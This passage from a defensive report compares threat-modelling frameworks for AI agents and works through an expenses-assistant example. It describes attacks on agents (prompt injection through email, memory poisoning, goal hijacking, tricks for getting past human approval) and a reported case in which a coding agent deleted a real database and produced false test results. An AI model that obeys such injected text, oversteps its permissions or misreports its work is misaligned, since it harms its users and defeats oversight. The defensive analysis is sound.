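Memory is a good test of these boundaries because an agent both stores it and acts on it. The schemes give several answers:

- **Data:** *MAESTRO Layers* lists memory poisoning under data operations, and also under foundation models if the memory is used to train the model.
- **Data and agent execution:** Arora and Hastings include records of past interactions and user context in their data layer, but the agent's access to its memory stores belongs to agent execution.
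- **Data and orchestration:** Ciancaglini and colleagues put both long-term and short-term memory in the data layer. An agent may also keep its current position in a task in short-term memory, and they class an attack on that record under orchestration.
- **The agent:** The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used security controls, divides the field into models, agents and the protocol that connects agents to tools. As TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* reports, CIS groups memory with the agent.

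None of these schemes gives memory its own layer, and it probably doesn't need one, because the data and framework layers already separate two weaknesses that need different fixes. Suppose an agent's memory contains the false entry "invoices from this supplier need no approval". If an attacker edited the memory file directly, the data store was badly protected, and the fix is to restrict who can write to it. If the agent saved the entry itself after reading a hostile email, the store worked as designed, but the framework's rule for what an agent may remember was weak, and tighter file permissions wouldn't help.

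A team could make this its sorting rule by classifying a memory attack by how the false entry got in. It would record the later harm, such as an unapproved payment, in a separate field. If the rule were simply to file memory "under data", the team would check the file permissions and might overlook the email.

### MAESTRO on a network-monitoring agent

Huang co-wrote several applications of MAESTRO, including the work on TITO and *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025), which applies it to a protocol that agents use to communicate. *Securing Agentic AI*, an August 2025 study by Zambare, Thanikella and Liu of Texas Tech University, is therefore valuable as a trial by outsiders. It is separate from the discussion paper behind the payroll example, which has the same main title.

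The team built an agent that watches network traffic. It captures packets, measures performance and looks for signs of attack. A language model interprets the results and suggests responses, and operators follow all this on a live dashboard. The agent also keeps a history of past attacks, which it uses to decide how long to record traffic when something looks suspicious.

Zambare and colleagues identified ten threats, assigned them to MAESTRO's layers and scored each one with the formula

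$$R = P \times I \times E$$

where $P$ is the likelihood of the threat, $I$ its impact and $E$ how easy it is to exploit. Each factor is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), so $R$ runs from 1 to 27. The paper gives a main layer for each threat twice, once in a table that maps threats to layers and once beside the scores.

| Threat | Layer in the mapping | Layer beside the score | $P \times I \times E$ | $R$ |
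|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 4 | 4 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Manipulation of the model's reasoning | 1 | 1 | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Exploitation of planning | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Exploitation of several agents | 7 | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| Manipulation of instructions | 7 | 3 | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Manipulation of memory | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| Harmful use of critical systems | 4 | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
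| Supply-chain compromise | 6 | 2 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
| Poisoning of the knowledge base | 2 | 2 | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |

The two tables put four of the ten threats in different layers, although the same authors filled in both. Memory, for example, moves from the model to the agent framework. An earlier table in the paper uses different layer names and makes memory its own layer. This is only one paper, and some of the differences may be mistakes, but they suggest that MAESTRO's layer definitions leave a lot to individual judgement.

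The scores can rank threats roughly, but the ratings are ordered labels, so a score of 18 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 9. The formula may also count ease of exploitation twice, once directly and once through likelihood, because attackers are more likely to try an easy attack.

The team tested two of the threats on the prototype. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack five times at 10,000 packets per second. The gap between dashboard updates grew from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13 seconds. One passage instead describes an increase of "about 13 times", which would mean a gap of over a minute and a half. The smaller figure is more likely, since a log printed in the paper shows updates about 12 seconds apart.

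For the second test, the team added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy threat and recorded traffic for longer than its usual time, which was 34 seconds in one example. The resulting recordings were very large, which slowed detection and used up processing power and working memory. The paper doesn't give the longer recording time, so it is hard to say how severe the effect was. Still, the test shows that false data in layer 2 can exhaust resources in layer 4 of a running system.

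This result also casts doubt on the scores. Zambare and colleagues had rated knowledge-base poisoning hard to exploit, yet they count this test as an example of it and conclude that the attack takes little effort. If $E$ were 3 instead of 1, the score would rise from 9 to 27, level with resource exhaustion. Because the file also held the agent's own history, the test fits their definition of memory manipulation at least as well, and that threat scores 12. So an unclear boundary between memory and data can change which risk a team deals with first.

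The tests show that this prototype had two weaknesses. They provide much less evidence about MAESTRO, because nobody examined the same agent with STRIDE or without any method, and an experienced engineer might have suspected an unprotected history file anyway. The team did not test the other eight of the ten threats. The agent ran on a single machine, so no experiment supports the score for exploiting several agents. The team also proposed defences for every layer without measuring whether they worked. A fairer trial would give the same design to several teams, some using MAESTRO and some using STRIDE, and compare how many of the threats they found could be reproduced on the running system.

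## Which taxonomies sort by attack, cause or capability instead?

Many widely used lists of agent risks group them by what an attacker does or wants, the cause of a failure, the harm it does or the agent's capabilities, rather than by governance function or technical layer. OWASP considered following MAESTRO in its own work but decided against it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a reference guide to threats and mitigations, encourages practitioners to consider the method but warns that formal methods can deter newcomers. OWASP also wanted a narrower scope than MAESTRO's, which includes older threats to software and machine learning as well as those that agents add or change.

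### OWASP's 17 threats

The guide sorts mainly by type of attack. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the current version (1.1, December 2025) has 17 threats, up from 15 in the February 2025 version. A team answers six questions about its agent to find the threats that apply.

| Question about the agent | Threats if the answer is yes | One of OWASP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | Goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), untraceable actions (T8) | An attacker adds small sub-goals until the agent drifts from its task |
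| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucinations (T5) | An attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent books charter flights for free |
| Does it use tools or run commands? | Tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), code attacks (T11), protocol abuse (T16), supply-chain compromise (T17) | An attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one |
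| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing (T9) | An attacker finds an agent's access token in badly configured cloud storage and acts as the agent |
| Does it need people to take part? | Overwhelming the human reviewer (T10), manipulating the user (T15) | A business assistant swaps a supplier's bank details for the attacker's, and the user pays |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned communication (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on groups of agents (T14) | A rogue agent splits the approval of a fraudulent payment among several others |

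A team can answer these questions from a design document, before anyone has attacked the system. It can skip the last row if its agent works alone.

The threats overlap. In the payroll case, the hidden instruction changed the HR bot's goal (T6) and made it misuse its email tool (T2). OWASP calls this kind of takeover "agent hijacking" and mentions it under both threats. OWASP leaves general weaknesses in document retrieval to its separate Top 10 for language-model applications, so a team that used only the 17 threats might examine the bot's email tool closely and pay too little attention to the wiki.

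Some of the guide's examples don't fit their categories. OWASP lists an incident at Replit, a coding platform, under supply-chain attacks. Replit's coding agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between testing and live systems, among other things, but mentions no attacker and no compromised supplier. OWASP also defines T7 inconsistently. In one passage the behaviour arises without direct malicious input, while another includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. Teams that record incidents by threat number would need to choose one definition of T7 first.

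The guide pairs the threats with five playbooks of controls and divides the controls into prevention, response and monitoring. These categories match the Protect, Respond and Detect functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework quite closely.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) released a shorter list in December 2025, after a review by experts from NIST, Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations. It numbers the entries ASI01 to ASI10:

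1. Agent Goal Hijack: malicious input changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: someone exploits the agent's credentials or its excess permissions.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, plugin or other outside component brings in a weakness or a hostile instruction.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: the agent generates and runs a command that lets an attacker take over a system.
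6. Memory and Context Poisoning: false data in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions.
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: agents exchange messages without proper checks, so an attacker can forge or intercept them.
8. Cascading Failures: one fault spreads and grows across connected agents.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: an agent's persuasive, human-like manner leads a user into an unsafe action.
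10. Rogue Agents: a compromised agent departs from its intended scope and acts harmfully.

The descriptions of the last six follow a summary by the login-software company Auth0.

The entries overlap because they are different kinds of thing. Memory poisoning is a way of attacking an agent, while a cascading failure is a way a fault spreads, whatever started it. One poisoned memory could set off a cascade and so belong under both entries.

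Resource overload and untraceable actions are separate threats among the 17, but neither has its own entry in the shorter Top 10. A developer who tested only for the Top 10 might never check whether an attacker could use up the agent's computing resources, or whether the logs would show how it happened.

### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's aims

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting stolen data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An analyst can describe an incident as a sequence of pairs

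$$(a_1, t_1), (a_2, t_2), \dots, (a_n, t_n)$$

where $a_i$ is the tactic at step $i$ and $t_i$ the technique. In the payroll case, the attacker uses a hidden instruction to control the bot, then uses its email tool to get the file out. Each step has its own entry, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between prompt injection and data theft. The cost is that one incident has several entries, which complicates counting.

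Recording an attack's steps can show where to intervene. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS. The team diagrammed the attacks to look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint could stop several attacks that begin differently. For the HR bot, the email tool could be a chokepoint.

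Techniques also have maturity labels, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines by the available evidence:

- "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers act as attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels help a team separate attacks that have happened from those researchers have only shown to be possible. They don't measure frequency, though, and a technique could be common before anyone reports it.

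ATLAS changes quickly. In October 2025, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, with new entries for poisoning an agent's memory and its conversation threads. Version 5.1.0, released in November, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE added more agent techniques in February 2026 and updated ATLAS again in April. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that releases are now monthly. Any mapping of controls to ATLAS should therefore record the version used. Arora and Hastings, for example, checked their layers against 12 tactics, fewer than ATLAS has now.

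The catalogue is designed to record adversaries' tactics, so its main limit is that it leaves out failures with no adversary, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder after misreading a request.

### Cisco's combination of security and content safety

Cisco introduced its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025. It covers both security and content safety, and sorts first by the attacker's objective and then by technique. An attacker might use the same technique, such as a hidden instruction, for different objectives, such as stealing a payroll file or making a chatbot produce dangerous instructions. A security team would usually investigate the theft, while a content-safety team would review the chatbot's answer.

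Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that earlier frameworks didn't fully capture how AI could be manipulated, produce harmful output or take unexpected actions. Cisco wanted to give security teams and executives a common language for all of these. The scheme suits an organisation that wants one record of attacks across both fields. Sorting by objective is harder when the attacker's aim is unclear. Someone who tricks an agent into revealing its internal instructions may want the instructions themselves or may be preparing for a later theft. Cisco announced an update nine months after the first version, so organisations that use the framework need to record which version they follow.

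### The MIT repository's causes and harms

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other people's frameworks. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They point out that different frameworks often use different words for the same concern, so the total is a count of entries rather than distinct risks.

The AI Risk Repository sorts its entries by cause and by domain. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these three dimensions has two main values, which gives eight combinations. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake would be classified as "AI, unintentional, after deployment".

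The payroll leak is harder to classify. A person planted the instruction on purpose, but the bot retrieved the file and emailed it. An analyst who looks for the origin would record the cause as human and intentional, while one who looks at the last action might record it as AI and unintentional. This problem will be common with agents, because several decisions often separate a person's action from the harm.

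The domain taxonomy groups the same entries by their effects, in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) counts 24 subdomains under these. One, under AI system safety, covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. A fault that spreads from one agent to the next would fit there, but the deleted folder would not, because it involves a single agent.

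Some domains are not effects. "Malicious actors" describes who is responsible, and "multi-agent" describes the setting where something goes wrong. The payroll leak could go under privacy and security because of its harm, or under malicious actors because of its cause.

The repository is most useful for finding which risks others have described. A policy team could compare its draft with the 24 subdomains to look for missing subjects. The number of entries doesn't measure how dangerous a risk is, since a risk may have many entries only because many authors have written about it.

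### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides these into security failures and safety failures. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as when an attacker changes an agent's intent. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society, such as when an agent gives some people worse service without being told to.

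Microsoft also separates novel failures from existing ones. A novel failure is unique to agents, such as a fault in the messages between them. An existing failure, such as bias or hallucination, also occurs in other AI systems but may become more likely or more harmful in an agent. A team that already tests chatbots can use this division to see which tests to add and which to strengthen.

Microsoft uses "novel" to mean absent from AI systems that aren't agents, so a familiar attack can still be novel. What counts as novel could change as ordinary chatbots gain features that once belonged to agents. The security and safety categories can also overlap. An attacker who makes an agent treat some customers unfairly has damaged the agent's integrity, which is a security failure, and harmed its users, which is a safety failure.

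In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced version 2.0, with seven more categories:

| New failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply-chain compromise | An outside component contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal |
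| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and a coordinating agent doesn't check |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that operates a screen reads instructions that a person would not notice, such as tiny text |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step triggers a control |
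| Abuse of plugins or MCP | An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks a person to approve something |

Microsoft based much of the first version on interviews and threat modelling. For the second, it drew on a year of attacks against working agents. Its testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. They wore reviewers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, once someone had started the agent, an outside input led to data theft or access to other systems with no further human involvement. Testers often learned how to attack an agent by asking it what tools it had.

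These findings are better evidence than predictions, but Microsoft's announcement describes the frequencies only in words such as "very high". It omits how many systems the team tested and which of the original predictions turned out to be wrong. The results show that the attacks work on real systems, but not how common they are elsewhere.

The new categories also overlap. A hidden instruction in a third-party tool's description, for example, could count as supply-chain compromise or as abuse of MCP. Microsoft recommends using the taxonomy for threat modelling, not as a compliance checklist.

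### Singapore's capability framework

Khoo and colleagues' Agentic Risk and Capability framework is distinctive because it starts from what an agent can do, such as running code, searching the web or making a business transaction. Each capability brings its own risks and controls. The framework also covers risks from the agent's parts and from the design of the whole system.

This approach helps an organisation that has many agents. The organisation could set the same minimum controls for any agent that can send official emails, whether it is used in HR or sales. It can also assess an agent before anyone has described an attack on it, and reassess it when a developer adds a capability.

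A combination of capabilities can be more dangerous than any of them alone, as with the HR bot's access to payroll files and to outside email. With $n$ capabilities there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs to consider, which is 45 for an agent with ten capabilities, even before anyone looks at groups of three. A team that reviews one capability at a time could miss a dangerous pair. OWASP describes a similar danger, in which an agent chains several tools and gets round the restrictions on each one.

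Sorting by capability is close to sorting by layer when a capability belongs to one component, such as a tool that runs code. The two methods differ when a capability depends on several components. To send an official email, the HR bot needs a model to write it, software to call the email tool and an account with permission to send. A capability review would treat sending the email as one activity, whereas a MAESTRO review would examine several layers.

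### The joint guidance of 2026

Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has six authoring agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort agent risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks include excess permissions, stolen credentials and agents that pose as other agents.
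- Design and configuration risks include unvetted components, poor separation between systems, and permissions that the system checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks include misunderstood goals, deceptive actions, unexpected capabilities and manipulation by attackers.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, as when one error spreads.
- Accountability risks include opaque decisions, poor logs and inaccurate answers.

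The groups follow different principles. Privilege covers what an agent can access, behaviour covers what it does, and accountability mainly covers whether anyone can explain its actions afterwards. Third-party components appear under both design and structure. Inaccurate answers fit awkwardly under accountability, since an agent can give a wrong answer even when its logs are perfect.

One of the agencies' examples shows how the choice of group can affect the remedy. An organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to its files. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agencies place this under behaviour, but they explain that the agent's permissions allowed the deletion. A team that treated the case only as bad behaviour might try to make the model more cautious. Removing the agent's access to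 the logs would be more reliable, because it would work even if the model misjudged the request.

The five groups work better as headings for general advice than as a tool for threat modelling, for which the agencies recommend up-to-date taxonomies such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. The agencies also want organisations to manage agent risks within their existing security frameworks, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The HR bot would not meet that last condition, whichever group its risk belonged to, because it has access to payroll files.

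### Principles of division compared

| Scheme | Principle of division | Question it helps answer | Likely place of the payroll leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 17 threats | Type of attack or failure, which users find through the agent's features | Which threats apply to this design? | Goal manipulation and tool misuse |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Priority; the entries mix attacks and failures | What should we check first? | Goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse |
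| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's aim at each stage, then technique | How does the attack proceed, and where can we stop it? | A sequence from prompt injection to data theft |
| Cisco's framework | Attacker's objective, then technique | What does the attacker want, in security or content safety? | An attack aimed at stealing data |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the risk, intent and timing | How did the risk arise? | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional; after deployment |
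| MIT domain taxonomy | Mainly the area of harm | Which subjects has a policy left out? | Privacy and security, or malicious actors |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Security or safety; novel or existing | Which tests should we add for agents? | An existing security failure |
| Agentic Risk and Capability framework | Mainly what the agent can do | Which controls does each capability need? | File access combined with email |
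| Joint guidance of 2026 | Mixed: access, design, behaviour, connections and accountability | What should an organisation consider before adopting agents? | Privilege and behaviour |

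## How is a threat model built for an agent with tools and memory?

Suppose a team is building a threat model for a company's expenses assistant. It reads invoices that arrive by email, replies to suppliers with questions, keeps notes in memory between sessions and can order payments. Payments of up to $2,000 go through automatically, and a finance clerk approves anything larger.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

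The team begins by listing what it wants to protect:

- the money the assistant can pay out
- the supplier register, which holds each supplier's bank details
- the assistant's memory
- the credentials for the mailbox and the payment service
- personal and business data in invoices and expense claims
- the log of the assistant's actions

Memory belongs on the list because later payments depend on it, though it is easy to overlook because it contains little of value to a thief.

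Next, the team maps how data moves through the system:

1. A supplier, an employee or a stranger sends an email to the invoice mailbox.
2. The assistant's software passes the email and its attachments to the model.
3. The model reads the supplier register and its notes from earlier sessions.
4. The model writes new notes to memory, such as "this supplier bills quarterly".
5. The model replies to the supplier or proposes a payment.
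6. The payment tool sends the order to the bank, or to the clerk if the amount is over the limit.
7. The software records each step in the log.

The mailbox is a trust boundary because anyone can send an email to it. The payment tool is another because it turns text into a transfer of money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A payment order with the right credentials therefore proves only that the assistant sent it.

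The boundary between the model and its memory is the easiest to miss, because the company owns the memory store and the same assistant writes to it and reads from it. A note that the model copied from an email deserves no more trust than the email did. Unless the store records where each note came from, the assistant will treat a stranger's claim and the finance team's instructions as equally reliable in the next session.

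### Applying STRIDE to each part

STRIDE is a list of six types of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. A team goes through its diagram and asks which of the six could affect each part.

| Threat | Meaning | In the expenses assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger's email appears to come from a regular supplier |
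| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder edits the supplier register or the memory file |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The log doesn't show whether the clerk or the assistant started a payment |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A reply to a supplier includes an employee's bank details |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of large attachments holds up genuine invoices |
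| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond those granted | The assistant gets a payment over $2,000 past the clerk |

This pass is quick and leads to useful controls, such as sender checks, limits on who can edit the register, and a log that the assistant can't change. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, gives an example where it may be enough. An AI travel agent only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database, so it faces much the same threats as an ordinary program would in the same position.

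STRIDE fits less well as an agent does more, because a conventional diagram gives each part one role. Bishop Fox observes that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The expenses assistant, for example, processes invoices, holds notes, carries text from the mailbox towards the payment tool, and orders payments as an employee would.

A review can also approve every part and miss an attack that passes through all of them. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, gives the example of an office assistant whose mailbox, document search, model and tools each have sensible access controls. Yet an attack using a flaw like EchoLeak, which attackers could exploit in Microsoft Copilot without the user clicking anything, moves through such parts while each works as designed. In the expenses assistant, the mailbox may accept a hostile email, the memory a note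 from the authorised assistant, and the payment tool a valid order.

This mainly criticises applying STRIDE one part at a time. Schneider accepts that a team can see the problem by applying STRIDE to the whole attack path. A false note could reasonably count as tampering even though an authorised program wrote it, but the reviewer has to ask who supplied the content, as well as who had permission to save it, to see that.

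STRIDE also gives little help with accidental errors. If the assistant reads $125.00 as $1,250.0 and pays the larger amount, the error involves no spoofing or tampering.

### Going through the same assistant by layer

*Case Studies*, part of the community playbook for MAESTRO, describes an expense-reimbursement agent that closely resembles the expenses assistant. It takes this agent from OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) and presents the threats as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. The first six threats below come from that case, arranged by the MAESTRO layer where each seems to fit best. The last is an addition for the expenses assistant.

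| Layer | Threat |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | The model approves a claim once and flags an identical one the next time |
| Data operations | The assistant applies an old expenses policy because nobody updated the searchable copy |
| Agent frameworks | A flaw in the workflow lets the assistant skip the validation step |
| Deployment and infrastructure | Someone leaves the service account's credentials in a code repository |
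| Evaluation and observability | An intruder deletes particular log entries and leaves the others |
| Security and compliance | The policy engine applies a general spending limit instead of the department's own |
| Agent ecosystem | A supplier's billing agent sends misleading invoice data |

This pass finds several problems that need no attacker, which the STRIDE pass could easily miss. For example, an outdated policy can cause wrong payments even if every sender is honest and every password is safe. But a list of layers doesn't show who might cause each problem, so Bishop Fox recommends adding STRIDE's view of actors and trust boundaries. Its article also lists excessive permissions under layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another.

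The separate entries don't show how one fault leads to another. *Case Studies* treats threats that cross layers as the most serious, and describes a chain in which the model invents an expenses rule, the document search finds text that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim. MAESTRO has a step for finding such chains, but a team could complete it and still consider only what happens between opening an invoice and paying it. Because the assistant has memory, the team also needs to consider what could happen the next month.

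### Harm that appears in a later session

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), which sorts nine threats into five domains. One domain, "temporal persistence", is for threats that last over time. It contains a single threat, which includes poisoned knowledge, poisoned memory and "belief loops".

In a belief loop, an agent treats the result of its own mistake as evidence that it was right. Suppose the expenses assistant has a false note about a supplier's bank account. It pays the account and records a successful payment. Next month, it finds that record and concludes that the account must be correct, and each further payment adds another record that seems to support the false note.

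Narajala and Narayan rate the likelihood of this threat as high, its impact as severe and the difficulty of detecting it as extreme. They warn that poisoned memory may affect an agent days, weeks or months later, which makes the cause hard to trace. For example, if the company deletes its detailed logs after 30 days and the wrong payment happens on day 40, investigators may find the false note but not the email it came from.

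The team should also ask about everything the assistant stores. Who could have influenced this note? How long will it last? Which later decisions will use it? If it turns out to be false, can the team find and correct everything that depended on it? The answers affect how long the company keeps its logs and whether notes should expire.

ATFAA's main defence against poisoned memory is integrity verification, which includes cryptographic checks that detect unauthorised changes to stored data. These would catch direct edits to the memory file, but not a false note saved by the assistant itself. A team needs a separate control on what the assistant may save, such as requiring it to check any bank details against the supplier register before storing them.

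ATFAA's "temporal persistence" category is also narrower than its name suggests. The framework puts the gradual drift of an agent's goals over many sessions under "cognitive architecture", although Narajala and Narayan describe its effects as delayed too. A team that looked only under temporal persistence would miss this drift.

The framework is based on a literature review, theoretical analysis and case studies, and seven researchers and practitioners reviewed a draft. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that they did not test it extensively against live systems, so its ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) credits ATFAA with explicitly modelling how poisoned memory reinforces itself, but judges its coverage weakest for behaviour inside the model, web and interface design, and the combined effects of several frameworks.

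### Rating the whole path

The team can now connect the findings in one attack path. A malicious invoice gives false payment details for a supplier. The assistant treats them as true and saves them in a note. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives from that supplier, and the assistant uses the note to order a payment to the wrong account.

The chances in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

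| Step | Part of the system | Day | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts the false claim | Model | 1 | 0.3 |
| The assistant saves it in memory | Data | 1 | 0.5 |
| A later session relies on it and orders the payment | Agent framework and tools | 22 | 0.4 |

All three steps have to happen, so the chance that one hostile invoice leads to a wrong payment is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.06$$

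or 6%. Now suppose the company adds a check on memory writes, which cuts the chance of saving the false claim from 0.5 to 0.1. The result is

$$0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.012$$

or 1.2%. The check removes four-fifths of the risk on this path even though the model is just as easy to mislead as before.

If separate teams each rated only their own layer, they could assess the same path very differently. The model team might record a 30% chance of a misread invoice, with little harm because no money has moved. The data team might record a 50% chance of an inaccurate note, also with little apparent harm. The payments team would see an order from an authorised account for a permitted amount, and might record no threat. Nobody would have a strong reason to fund the memory check, because the loss it prevents happens in another team's part of the system.

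Separate ratings can also exaggerate the risk. If the wrong payment is worth $2,000 and someone multiplies that by the highest of the three chances, they get an expected loss of $1,000 per hostile invoice. Multiplying by the chance of the whole path succeeding gives $120, or $24 with the memory check.

The calculation only works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The 0.4 has to be the chance that the assistant acts on this particular false note, which someone wrote to influence a payment. The chance that it acts on an average note could be much lower.

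An attacker can also try again, so a low success rate for one attempt doesn't make the path safe. If 20 hostile invoices arrived and each had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one wrong payment would be $1 - 0.94^{20}$, or about 71%. With the memory check, it would be about 21%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that resists one invoice may resist similar ones.

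Nobody will know these chances exactly, and errors multiply. If all three original figures were twice the true ones, the total would be eight times too high. The comparison between controls is more reliable, because cutting the chance of the middle step to a fifth cuts the total to a fifth, whatever the chances of the other two steps.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team can also remove dangerous combinations from the design before it estimates how likely an attack is. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker.

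Instructions from the owner and text from a web page reach a language model as one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably identify which parts it should follow. Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 of attacks that exploit this weakness, affecting products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The companies fixed most of them quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Willison distrusts filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through.

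Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens this idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Expenses assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: processes untrustworthy inputs | Reads email from anyone |
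| Access to private data | B: has access to sensitive systems or private data | Reads bank details and expense claims, and can use the payment service |
| Ability to communicate externally | C: changes state or communicates externally | Replies to suppliers and orders payments |

The assistant breaks both rules, and a fix for one may not fix the other. If the company stopped it from replying to suppliers and blocked every other way for it to send data out, it would no longer have the lethal trifecta, but it could still send money to the wrong account. Willison's rule is about data theft, whereas Meta's third property includes any change of state, so it also covers payments.

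Meta describes what happens when a developer removes or restricts each property of an email agent. Its options carry over to the expenses assistant fairly well:

- **Without A:** the assistant reads only invoices from trusted suppliers. This excludes strangers but not an attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox.
- **Without B:** it has no access to financial systems or private data. This is safe but leaves it unable to do its job.
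- **Without C:** it prepares payments, and a person confirms each one. Alternatively, the payment tool accepts only accounts in a register that the assistant can't edit.

The register is probably the best choice for small, routine payments. It works even when the false note misleads the model, and it doesn't depend on a tired clerk noticing a changed account number. *Case Studies* likewise recommends hard limits for financial actions and warns against controls that rely on the model complying. The company would still need a safe way to update the register when a supplier really changes banks.

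Both rules need care when an agent has memory. The company could split the work into two sessions. One would read emails and save notes (A and C), and the other would read the notes and order payments (B and C). The false note would still pass from the first session to the second and cause a wrong payment, even though each session has only two properties and so appears to follow the Rule of Two. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, meaning the model starts without the earlier text, but loading old notes puts some of that text back.

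The rule can handle this if the team treats any note that came from an email as untrustworthy input, however old it is. The payment session would then have all three properties and need supervision. The coding agent in one of Meta's examples filters data by who wrote it, and the expenses assistant could filter its notes the same way. Schneider recommends checking every type of session for the trifecta, and that check also needs to count these notes as untrustworthy input.

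The Rule of Two reduces the worst effects of prompt injection, but Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. For example, an assistant that reads only trusted invoices could still pay one twice.

### ATAG's attack graphs

An attack graph shows how one weakness can make another attack possible. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a program that builds such graphs for computer networks, to applications with several AI agents.

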